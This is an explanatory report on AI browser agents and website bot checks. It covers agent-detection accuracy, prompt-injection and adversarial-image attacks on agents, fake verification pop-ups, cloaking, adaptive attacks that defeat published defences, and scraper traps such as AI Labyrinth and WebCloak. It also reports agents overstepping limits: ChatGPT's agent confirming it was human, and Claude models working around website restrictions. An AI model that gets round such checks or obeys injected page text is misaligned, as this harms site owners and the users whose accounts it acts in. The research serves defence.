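The claim about cost also needs a larger test. In the experiment with different models, the agents made 800 login attempts, while a credential-stuffing campaign may make millions. Google lists heavy traffic from one source among the reasons for a low score, so a borrowed history might stop earning high scores well before an attacker had made that many attempts.

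Evidence from real attacks is more limited, but it also suggests that puzzles no longer work. Ousat and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security firm Kasada on 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk. About 65% of the attacks used solver services and residential proxies, even though 85% of the targets had bot detection.

### When the agent uses its user's browser

An agent that runs in its user's browser is the hardest kind for a site to recognise, because it shares the user's IP address, browser fingerprint and cookies. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) reported that Atlas and Comet appear in sites' logs as normal Chrome sessions, so a publisher that blocks them may also block human readers.

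Checks for stolen accounts don't separate the two either. Google Cloud's *Detect and prevent account-related fraudulent activities on websites* describes a service that recognises a user's known devices and lets a site make it easier to log in from them. An agent on one of those devices gets the same easy login. A cloud agent logs in from an unfamiliar machine, much as a thief with the password would.

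Sites can still check behaviour, such as typing and pointer movement. The students in the study by Wang and colleagues typed more slowly and unevenly than any of the seven agents, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. All seven agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they were about to click. But this difference may not last. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents and recorded mouse movement between clicks from three of them.

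Behaviour also takes time to observe, so a site that has to decide as the page opens can't use it. Wang and colleagues' classifier reached its best performance after about a minute when it combined behaviour with browser traits, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most agents finished the researchers' tasks within three minutes.

None of these studies had a person and an agent take turns in one session, though many customers will use agents this way. Someone might choose a flight, let the agent fill in the passengers' details, and then take over to pay. A site can probably recognise today's agents when they do a whole task alone, but nobody has yet shown that it can tell when a user hands over to an agent partway through.

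### How accurate agent detection is

Three studies from May and June 2026 trained classifiers to recognise agents. The table gives the average percentage of visits each classifier assigned to the right kind of visitor. For Kang and colleagues, "browser traits" covers only the details a browser sends with its requests.

| Study | Visitors | Browser traits | Behaviour | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
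| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, 3 automation programs, the researchers themselves | 93.1 | not tested | 99.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 56 students | 84.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 people | 82.0 | 100 | 100 |

These scores are impressive, but they come from closed tests, in which every visitor belongs to a group the classifier has trained on. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task it hadn't trained on, it identified only 70 to 84% of visits correctly from behaviour alone, but 94 to 97% from all signals together. Kang and colleagues found that their classifier was much weaker early in a visit. After three requests, its F1 score, which missed cases and false alarms both lower, was only a little above 60%.

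Sites that rely on behaviour also have trouble with new agents. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of 14 AI models was behind a visitor already known to be an agent, using its actions on Wikipedia and Amazon. F1 scores reached up to 96% when the agent software stayed the same. When the software changed, the classifier did hardly better than chance, although training on both kinds of software brought back most of the accuracy. The paper also left one model at a time out of the training data to test whether the classifier would recognise it as unfamiliar. For most models the classifier did somewhat better than guessing, but for one it did worse than guessing on three of the four sets of tasks. A site using this method would have to keep collecting examples and retraining.

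A shop most needs to know how often the classifier mistakes a customer for a bot, and these studies don't establish that. Wang and colleagues' classifier mistook no humans for bots when it used all signals, but the test included only about 109 human sessions, all by students at one university. With so few sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%. Kang and colleagues also had no false alarms, but they tested only 30 people, so the true rate could be nearly 10%. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, every human visit came from the researchers' own two laptops, so the results can't be used to predict errors on other people's machines.

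The Google and Cloudflare documents cited here don't report how often real visitors are mistaken for bots. In *reCAPTCHA v3 Low Score Issues* (2025), a post on a Google Cloud forum, a site owner complained that v3 flagged about 26% of requests and that a real customer had been blocked while registering. This is one complaint, and many of the flagged requests may have been bots.

### Why a small error rate can block so many customers

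Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many mistakes, because most visits aren't abusive. For example, a hypothetical site gets 1,000,000 visits, 20,000 (2%) of them abusive. Its bot check blocks 90% of the abusive visits and 1% of the 980,000 legitimate ones. That makes 18,000 correct blocks and 9,800 mistaken ones, so about 35% of its blocks are mistakes.

Now suppose that 50,000 of the legitimate visits come from customers' agents, and that the check flags 60% of them. Nothing else changes.

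| Invented example | No agents | 50,000 customers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive visits blocked | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Other customers' visits blocked | 9,800 | 9,300 |
| Customers' agents blocked | 0 | 30,000 |
| All blocks | 27,800 | 57,300 |
| Mistaken blocks | 9,800 (35%) | 39,300 (69%) |

The check still recognises people and abuse as well as it did before. It correctly recognised 30,000 visitors as programs but wrongly treated them as abusive. Better detection of humans would hardly help, because even if the check never blocked another person by mistake, 30,000 of its 48,000 blocks (63%) would still hit customers' agents.

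In the version without agents, a more accurate check would solve most of the problem. For only a tenth of its blocks to be mistakes, the site would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 1,500 human sessions with no false alarms, many more sessions than any of the three fingerprint studies had.

When agents visit, a site needs a way to tell a customer's program from an abuser's. It could give more weight to history, such as a familiar device or an account with years of normal purchases. reCAPTCHA v3 seems to have done something similar on Ousat and colleagues' pages. Puzzles tested what a visitor could do, but this check relies on a history that may belong to someone else. An agent that uses a customer's browser has that customer's history, but someone who buys or steals an established account also gets its history and may score just as well.

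## Can a web page deceive an agent through what it shows?

Web pages can deceive browser agents, and many did in published tests. Attack success rates ranged from over 90% against small open models to almost zero against the newest models in their developers' own tests. The attacks work because people and software can read the same picture differently, which is also what CAPTCHAs relied on.

### Pictures that only machines misread

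An *adversarial image* is one designed to make a machine misread it, often while people read it correctly. An image classifier calculates a score for each possible label from the brightness of every pixel. Someone with a copy of the classifier can work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel slightly to raise the score of a wrong label. Each change has little effect, but even a small photograph contains about 150,000 brightness values, and the effects add up. The classifier may then label a cat as a toaster while a person still sees an ordinary cat.

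CAPTCHA designers saw a use for adversarial noise because it should make a puzzle harder only for software, while warped letters also make it harder for people. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*, call this approach "an ideal solution" to the trade-off between security and ease of use.

Osadchy and colleagues published an early design, DeepCAPTCHA, in 2017. *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) describes it as taking pictures that software classifies correctly and adding noise that image filters can't remove. The method didn't work for text puzzles, so the 2019 paper proposed others that cover both text and pictures. Later designers tried optical illusions, in which people notice a hidden shape that image models tend to miss. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025) generates new pictures from a description instead of altering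 existing ones, and reports that they fooled an unfamiliar model nearly 99.4% of the time.

A site can't infer from that figure how long the advantage would last, because solvers can adapt. A solver's developer can collect the altered pictures, pay people to label them, and retrain the model. The developer can also blur, compress or redraw each picture before the model classifies it, which destroys many kinds of noise. Xu and colleagues treat such countermeasures as a threat to the whole approach. The site could respond with new noise, but it would have to guess which model the solver now uses. Adversarial noise also doesn't work against solver services that employ people.

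### When the page's author is the attacker

Browser agents reverse these roles. A site uses a CAPTCHA image to block abusive bots, which it intends to misread the image. A browser agent is a legitimate visitor that needs to read the page correctly for its user, but someone who supplied part of the page may want it to fail. That person could be the site's owner, since some owners deliberately mislead unwanted bots, or it could be a seller who posts a product photo, an advertiser, or a stranger who leaves a comment. The agent may be signed in to the user's email, shopping and bank accounts at the time.

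*Prompt injection* is the use of text or images to make an AI system follow someone other than its user. OpenAI explains in a post about its Atlas browser that an attacker can now target the agent instead of tricking a person or finding a flaw in the browser. Such attacks are hard to prevent because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one input. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to obey only the user's request, but the model still has to read both to do its job.

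An early way to deceive agents was to show them misleading pop-ups that experienced people would usually ignore. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added such pop-ups to two sets of practice tasks, one on a desktop computer and one on websites. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked it 86% of the time on average, and 73% of the time on the websites.

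In those tests, the attacker knew what the user had asked for and worded the pop-up to match. When the attacker had to guess the task from the rest of the screen, GPT-4o's rate on the websites fell from 62% to 8%. Most advertisers don't know what an agent's user wants, so the lower rate probably fits a random advertisement better. But a seller of dental chews can be fairly sure why an agent has opened the page, so the higher rate may fit better there.

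Other attacks put an instruction in plain sight and rely on the agent to obey it. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and a messaging service. They wrote 306 cases in which a pop-up, email or chat message told the agent to do something its user hadn't asked for, such as sending away a private file. Six models running in the Browser Use software completed between 74% and 100% of these unrequested tasks on the imitation of Amazon, and between 30% and 50% in email.

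Two Claude models did better overall in Anthropic's own agent software, which had extra protection against injection, completing less than 60% of the attacker's tasks on every site. Cao and colleagues partly credit the protection, but their results are mixed. On Amazon, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 32% of the attacker's tasks with Anthropic's software and 100% with Browser Use. On the messaging service, it completed 46% with Anthropic's software and 17% with Browser Use. The two kinds of agent also faced different cases, so this comparison can't isolate the protection's effect.

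Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task, which was to send something, far more often when the user's own task also involved sending. The rate was 97% when the user had asked it to reply to emails and 17% when the user wanted a summary.

### Small changes to a picture

An attacker can also alter an image instead of the text. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) altered a single image, such as a seller's product photo, that took up less than 5% of the page. The changes were too small for people to notice. In 200 tasks on practice versions of a shop, a classified-advertisements site and a forum, the attacks hijacked agents up to 67% of the time. Some made an agent report a false colour or price, and others made it put the attacker's product in the basket.

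Wu and colleagues also tested agents in which a second model reviews the first one's work. The reviewer cut the attack's success by 23% when the attacker ignored it. But the reviewer looks at the same untrusted page, so an attacker can manipulate it too. When the attacker targeted both models, the agent was up to 20% easier to hijack than it was without a reviewer.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, used a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the click the attacker wanted. By that measure, the best earlier method worked 17.4% of the time. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted their images to one fixed output from the model, but a real shop reorders its listings, so the output that selects the attacker's product changes between visits. Han and colleagues designed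 images that kept working when the listings moved. Across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a practice site, these images succeeded 91.9% of the time.

This is a worst case because the researchers had the agents' code and complete access to the models. An attacker can get that access for open models but not for closed ones such as Claude or GPT. The images also worked, however, on some models that the researchers hadn't used to prepare them. The attacker's position on the page is realistic. As in *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker controls one legitimate picture area on an otherwise trustworthy page, which is about what an advertiser or a marketplace seller gets.

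### Fake verification pages

An attacker can also imitate the bot checks that real sites use and make the fake check's button lead to something harmful. This imitation may become more useful to attackers as agents get better at completing real checks.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI. They placed pop-ups over screenshots of ten real websites. The pop-ups imitated requests to prove that the visitor is human, to sign in, or to grant a permission. Their wording was ordinary, and only the page's code showed that the button led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in form or a fake permission page. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed into the form or granted the permission.

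The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 89% of runs when the agent received a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and in 92% when it received only the screenshot.

Cao and colleagues' pop-ups openly show what the attacker wants, and several of the defences that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tried stopped nearly all of them. The same defences did much worse against the imitation checks, which contain only requests that legitimate sites make every day. A detector that examines the screenshot can't find the harmful part because the screenshot doesn't contain it.

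Mascellino reported in June 2026 that the security firm LayerX had also got several commercial AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their own safeguards (*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

### Rates for the newest models

AI laboratories publish test results for their models in documents called *system cards*. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported tests of prompt injection against agents that control a whole computer, not only a browser. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

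If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 tries about 98% of the time. The figure was lower even after 200 tries, so the attempts weren't independent. This suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was vulnerable to others.

Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, lists one successful attack in 148 browser tests without safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

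OpenAI's tests are different, so its rates aren't directly comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded 2.94 to 3.77% of the time on average when the malicious instruction arrived in outside material such as a web page, email or file. When the attacker typed the instruction directly, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

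The drop from 17.8% to less than 1% in a few months, at least on computer tasks, is a large improvement. But if each scenario counts as one trial, no successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Even a lower rate would matter, because an attacker can show one page to many agents. An advertisement that works 0.5% of the time would hijack 50 of the 10,000 agents that read it. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

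These low rates don't contradict the high ones from AdaptiveVPI, because Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested small models, while the laboratories tested large ones that they had trained to resist injection. Neither set of results shows how often AdaptiveVPI's fake checks would fool Opus 5. The Decoder's report also ties the near-immunity of Opus 5 to Anthropic's own software, so an agent that another company builds on the same model might be easier to deceive.

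### Defences against attackers who adapt

Some CAPTCHAs, such as eBay's audio puzzles, looked strong only when tested against software that wasn't designed to solve them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same testing error in research on language models.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack program that took no account of the defence. The new tests used attacks tailored to each defence and revised after each attempt. Programs generated some of these attacks, and participants in an online contest with more than 500 people wrote others. Success rates rose above 90%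 for most of the defences.

Some defences try to separate instructions from page content. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The marks make the user's request clearer, but an attacker can present the harmful step as something the agent must do first to fulfil that request.

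Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test but 96% of the time when attackers adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on adversarial images, where training on a fixed collection of altered pictures gave little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack that the training covered.

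Classifiers scan the input or output for signs of an attack and block whatever they flag. Nasr and colleagues tested four of them. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Many of the attack texts that got through looked harmless out of context, so a stricter filter would have blocked more legitimate material.

A defence called MELON depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since the outside material must then have caused them. Adaptive attacks beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

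Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a classifier's confidence score. Their results show that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, but not that a typical attacker will. The team still recommends classifiers because they take few resources to run and can stop careless attacks.

AdaptiveVPI applied the same idea to what an agent sees. For each defence, an attacking program had at most ten tries per page to adjust the pop-up's wording and appearance. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack achieved its goal. "With page elements" means the agent also received the list of buttons and fields.

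| Defence | With page elements, fixed | With page elements, adaptive | Screenshot only, fixed | Screenshot only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD, which gives the agent examples of refusing | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
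| A written warning taken from VPI-Bench | 89.4 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 99.1 |

Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. SnapGuard did raise alarms, but nearly all of them were triggered because the pages' visual complexity happened to fall below its limit, not because it detected the deception.

The attacking program was a small model with few tries, so a stronger attacker would probably do better. Attackers may not need access to the agent they want to deceive. The researchers took only the pages that had already worked on Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on two other models, where average success rates were between 84 and 95%.

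Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1% for both. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison used the fixed attack pages and not new ones adapted to the retrained detector.

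Checking actions has a similar drawback. With page elements, DeAction interrupted 43 of 60 runs on pages that contained no attack and at most an ordinary cookie banner. Han and colleagues found the same trade-off for altered pictures. Three existing defences had little effect, and defences designed for the attack reduced its success only when they also made the agent much worse at its normal work.

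### Denying a deceived agent the power to do harm

Advances in AI weakened CAPTCHAs, but recent system cards suggest that a more capable model can help defend against injection. Newer models are not always more resistant, though. In VPI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 37% of the attacker's tasks on Booking.com, compared with 12% for the older Sonnet 3.5.

A more basic difference is that an agent's operator can limit the harm after a defence fails. A CAPTCHA could only admit a visitor or refuse it, and a bot that got through could do whatever a person could. An agent can be given much less authority than its user has. If the operator's software won't let the agent send money, no deceptive page can make it do so.

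One way to narrow that authority is to ask the user before a consequential action, such as a payment or a password entry. Cao and colleagues recommend such permission checks, enforced by the surrounding system instead of the model. But the software has to recognise consequential actions, which aren't always obvious from the page. In AdaptiveVPI, one click on an ordinary-looking button started the malicious download, and the undefended agent with page elements clicked it in all 180 runs. If the software asks about every click instead, users will probably start approving without reading, or give up on the agent. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested a defence that asks the user, so their work gives no success rate to compare with those of other defences.

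A user or operator can also restrict the agent's accounts and tools in advance. About 72% of the cases in VPI-Bench required access to the user's computer, for example to read private files or run commands. An agent confined to a browser with no access to local files couldn't have completed those tasks. An agent that isn't signed in to the user's email can't forward messages, and a payment card with a low limit caps what a fake shop can take. A site could also enforce some of these limits if it could check what the user had allowed.

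Restrictions make the agent less useful, because the user has to step in for whatever it can't do. They also don't prevent harm from the actions the agent is still allowed to take. A shopping agent must be able to choose between products, and in Han and colleagues' attack the altered picture makes it choose the attacker's. A spending limit would reduce the loss, but the order would still go to the wrong seller.

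## What happens when sites set traps for automated visitors?

Some website owners defend their sites by planting hidden links, decoy pages and misleading text for scrapers. In published tests, some of these traps drew most of a program's requests or kept it from getting any images. A customer's browser agent can fall into the same traps, and fraudsters use very similar ones against the agent's user.

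### Why mislead a bot instead of blocking it

Crawlers can do serious damage to a site with few servers. Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025) describe a flood of requests that disrupted the library catalogue at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for several days in a row. Duke University Libraries sometimes added server capacity, but the bots seemed to use it up. Their requests came from a wide range of IP addresses.

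Sites can use a robots.txt file to ask bots to stay away, but *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) found that bots complied less as the file became stricter.

Blocking known crawlers by name leaves gaps too. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced scrapers by planting distinctive strings in web pages and checking which ones chatbots repeated. Some strings reached chatbots through other companies' crawlers. For example, Claude repeated strings served to Brave's crawler, and Perplexity repeated some served to a visitor that called itself Googlebot. A shop that also blocks Google's crawler risks its place in Google's search results.

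Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) adds that blocking a bot alerts its operator, who then changes approach until the requests get through again. If the site serves plausible but worthless pages instead, the bot wastes time and computing power on them, and its operator gets no warning until they look at what it has collected.

### Hidden links and decoy pages

A *honeypot* is bait that no legitimate visitor should touch. On a website, it is usually a link that people can't see but a program can find in the page's code and follow. Cloudflare's founders used the idea in 2004 for Project Honeypot, which shared lists of crawlers' addresses with participating sites. By 2025, according to Cloudflare, bots were checking for hidden links, and a single hidden link had become less effective.

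AI Labyrinth replaces the single link with a network of decoy pages. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised crawler, it adds hidden links to the page it sends. These lead to AI-generated pages that link to one another. Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation, so the pages contain scientific facts, though these are unrelated to the site. Cloudflare tags the pages to keep search engines from indexing them, and verified crawlers never receive the links. The company still offered the tool in August 2026, according to its documentation page, *AI Labyrinth*.

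Cloudflare also uses the labyrinth to detect bots. It reasons that no human would go four links deep into nonsense, so it adds any visitor that does to its list of known bad actors. Going that deep is good evidence that a visitor is a program, but it isn't good evidence that the program is malicious. A customer's agent could follow the links too, if Cloudflare mistakes it for a scraper and it reads the page's code. Cloud agents often share a fingerprint, so one agent following the links might count against other customers. Cloudflare's announcement gives no figures for how much scraping the labyrinth prevents or how often it catches the wrong visitor.

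United Nations University raises similar concerns about *tarpits*, traps that keep a crawler busy for as long as possible. Tarpits may also trap search engines' crawlers, which makes the site harder to find, and they waste energy. AI companies may just collect their data elsewhere.

*WebMaze* (2026) offers better evidence that decoys can occupy an AI system. It tested traps on AI-driven scanners, which search web applications for security flaws. Across 12 applications and three scanners, an average of 93.0% of the distinct pages a scanner requested were decoys. Even scanners told about the decoys and instructed to avoid them spent most of their effort on them.

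The 93% doesn't measure how much of the real site the scanners missed. A scanner that read all 20 real pages of a small site and then 266 decoys would produce the same percentage, even though it had missed nothing.

An agent can keep following references even when it doubts what it reads. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) gave models chains of false references. Claude 3.5 noticed that something was wrong and relied on what it already knew, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 treated the invented sources as authoritative. DeepSeek-V3 followed the chains furthest, despite being uncertain. The paper concludes that how far a model goes depends mainly on how readily it follows references, not on how sceptical it is. These models are now old, so the comparison is out of date.

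### A toll for every browser

Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso, makes each visitor's browser do a calculation before the site will load, but doesn't deceive anyone. The server sends a piece of text, and the browser has to find a number that, combined with the text, gives a result beginning with several zeros. The browser can only find one by trying many numbers, but the server can check the answer almost instantly. A correct answer lets the visitor in for a week. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported almost 200,000 downloads and said the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg use it.

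The puzzle takes far too little computation to deter a company with a data centre. Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* that a browser needs about 65,000 guesses on average, while a small cloud machine that Google offers free can make about two million a second. At that rate, the machine could gain a week's access to 11,508 sites in about six minutes. (The number of sites is a guess based on how many people had bookmarked the project.) People with slow devices wait much longer than the machine does.

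Anubis can still stop many scrapers because, as Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, the most common ones can't run the script that does the calculation. Any scraper that can run it gets in, because it is "functionally a browser". Browser agents use real browsers, so most should get through, as people do.

Anubis keeps out people who turn off JavaScript, use a text-only browser or have a machine too old to update, a trade-off that Iaso regrets. Ormandy lost normal access to the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive this way. Iaso also warns that Anubis prevents search engines from indexing a site. The project's description, *Anubis*, calls it "a bit of a nuclear response" that may shut out the Internet Archive, although site owners can make exceptions for chosen bots.

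### Pages that AI scrapers misread

In *WebCloak*, Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to make web pages unreadable to AI scrapers without changing how the pages look. The pages they collected averaged 332,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), more than many models could take in. Scrapers therefore use ordinary software to shorten a page before passing it to the model.

WebCloak interferes with both steps. It disguises images in the page's code, differently for each session, and a script restores them on the visitor's screen. It also surrounds each image with text, hidden from people, that tells the model the image is unavailable or off limits.

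According to Li and colleagues, WebCloak reduced scrapers' average recall, the share of a page's images that they found, from 88.7% to zero. Ousat and colleagues cite the 88.7% as a result for 32 scraper variants, but it is the average for three leading scrapers on 27 pages, chosen because they were the easiest to scrape. The 32 variants had only a five-page trial, without WebCloak. On all 237 pages, the three scrapers averaged between 54 and 63% before the defence and zero after it. (Another part of the paper puts the earlier figures at 60 to 71%.)

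The table gives recall on the 27 pages, in per cent, for WebCloak and four simpler defences.

| Version of the page | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crawl4AI | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 95.3 | 77.7 |
| All code scrambled | 0.0 | 95.3 | 74.6 |
| Images loaded later by a script | 0.0 | 89.8 | 74.3 |
| Image tags renamed in a fixed way | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain warnings to AI systems | 81.8 | 80.5 | 57.8 |
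| WebCloak | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Renaming the image tags worked nearly as well as WebCloak, and the conference's reviewers saw "limited advantage" in WebCloak over standard defences. Li and colleagues replied that a fixed change fails once an attacker spots the pattern. When they had Gemini study the altered pages and rewrite its scraping program, the program's recall rose to 52.3% against the renamed tags but only to 0.13% against WebCloak, which varies its changes. Attackers who knew how the full system worked never got above 1.58%.

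Those attackers only gave the scraper better instructions. Li and colleagues don't claim to stop an expert who reverse-engineers the restoring script, and Nasr and colleagues beat most prompt-injection defences with similarly determined attacks. WebCloak also must keep the picture visible to people, so an agent that works from screenshots can see it too. The two screenshot-based agents in the five-page trial did badly even without WebCloak, but current models are much better at operating a computer.

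A newer defence called CAPE reduced accuracy by 59.7% in real agent workflows built with LangGraph and GitHub Copilot, according to *Out of Sight* (2026). For a customer, this could be worse than a page the agent can't read at all, because an agent that misreads a page may pass on a wrong answer instead of reporting that it failed.

WebCloak's effect on ordinary visitors is less clear than the paper suggests. In a study of 35 people, over 91% said the protected pages didn't spoil their experience. But separate measurements showed the main content appearing between 1.0 and 4.5 seconds later. The paper calls the delay negligible and cites an increase of 0.88 seconds, but its results list that figure as the added delay before anything appears.

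Blind visitors could lose more, because WebCloak puts some of its misleading text in the image's written description, which screen readers read aloud. A blind visitor would at least lose the real description, and might hear the false one instead. Search engines also use these descriptions to identify what a picture contains. Li and colleagues tested neither screen readers nor search engines.

### Showing agents a different page

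*Cloaking* means showing different versions of a page to different visitors. Sites have long shown special pages to search engines' crawlers to improve their search rankings. Phishing sites use cloaking to show security firms a harmless page. AI Labyrinth is a mild form, since only suspected scrapers receive its links.

Agent-specific cloaking shows AI agents a different page from the one people see. In the test described in *A Whole New World*, people saw an ordinary page of technical documentation, while agents saw a page with instructions to provide a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked on all three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test used only one page and one piece of agent software, and newer models resist such instructions much better.

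Cloaking can also work without giving an AI agent any instruction it could refuse. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), from the security firm SPLX, describes a website for an invented designer. People saw a normal portfolio, while AI tools received accusations that the designer had sabotaged products, which Atlas and other tools repeated. SPLX also created five fictional job candidates and gave AI visitors an inflated résumé for one of them. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. With the résumé that people saw, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four candidates' scores stayed the same.

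CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content* points out that fraudsters could use the same method to show agents false prices or discounts. The user is unlikely to notice, because if they follow the agent's link to check a strange claim, they see the normal page and may conclude that the AI made the claim up. An SPLX engineer told CyberScoop that Google removes cloaked pages from its search results, but that OpenAI had no explicit rule against cloaking.

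False pages are only one kind of trap. The Decoder reports that a Google DeepMind paper sorts "AI agent traps" into six categories by what they target: an agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, dealings with other agents, or human supervisor. A co-author said that researchers had demonstrated attacks of every type.

### Why an agent can't tell a defence from an attack

WebCloak's hidden text works the same way as prompt injection, and Li and colleagues call their method "defensive prompt injection". The difference is the writer's purpose, which an agent can't determine from the page.

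Suppose an agent is comparing dental chews and finds hidden text saying that one product is off limits. If agents obey such text, a dishonest seller can use it to remove rivals from the comparison. Developers have good reason to protect users from this fraud by making agents ignore the text, but the agents will then also ignore owners who really do object to scraping. This part of WebCloak will probably become less effective as agents get safer.

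Agents face a similar problem when they decide whether to identify themselves. *A Whole New World* recommends that agents vary their fingerprints and blend in with human visitors, so that a cloaking site can't pick them out. But this makes them look more like the disguised scrapers that site owners set traps for. Agents that declare themselves are easier to recognise, and SPLX's website used such declarations to decide which visitors got the false page.

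Site owners can reply that bots that don't identify themselves aren't entitled to accurate pages. The owner pays for the server and has stated in robots.txt which bots may visit. An operator who ignores that file and disguises a bot as a person has broken the site's rules, and can hardly complain that the pages were worthless. Iaso similarly says that Anubis wouldn't need to exist if scrapers left sites alone when asked.

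This is a good argument against a bulk scraper, whose operator loses only some time and some material the owner never offered. It is much weaker against a customer's agent. The customer probably didn't decide how the agent identifies itself and may never have heard of robots.txt, but they lose money if the agent acts on a false price. Sites also misidentify visitors, so some false pages would reach people. And the argument doesn't justify deceiving agents that do declare themselves.

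The harm to a customer depends mostly on what the trap contains. An agent that enters AI Labyrinth wastes time on true but irrelevant pages, while one that receives a false price may place an order based on it. Site owners can waste a scraper's time without publishing anything false about their prices, stock or customers, and they can keep even harmless decoys away from the pages where people search and pay.

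## What should an agent do when it meets a check meant to stop bots?

An agent should usually hand the check to its user or stop, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published similar rules. Agents haven't always done this. In July 2025 ChatGPT's agent ticked a box to confirm that it was human, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had worked around restrictions on real websites when they couldn't finish a task.

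### The choices

Suppose an agent is buying dental chews and the shop asks it to prove it is human. The agent can solve the check itself or pause while the user solves it. It can say it is an agent and ask for access, though a typical bot check doesn't offer that option. It can look for another route the shop permits, such as an interface built for programs, or try another shop. Or it can stop and tell the user why.

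Solving the check is fastest for the user, but it overrides the site's intent. An agent that completes every check will also complete the fake ones that attackers build.

Handing the check to the user avoids much of this, but it only works if the user is there. It also looks a little like a solver service, since a person passes the test and a program carries on. Unlike a hired worker, who has no connection with the shop, the user is its real customer and will pay for the order. Handing over gives an accurate result if the shop only wants to know whether a customer is present, but it does nothing for a shop that objects to automated shopping.

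An agent that stops at these checks may lose access to fewer sites than one would expect. The agent in *Back to Basics* never solved CAPTCHAs, and most sites still let it in. But some of the sites that kept blocking it were very large, so a typical shopper would probably notice their absence.

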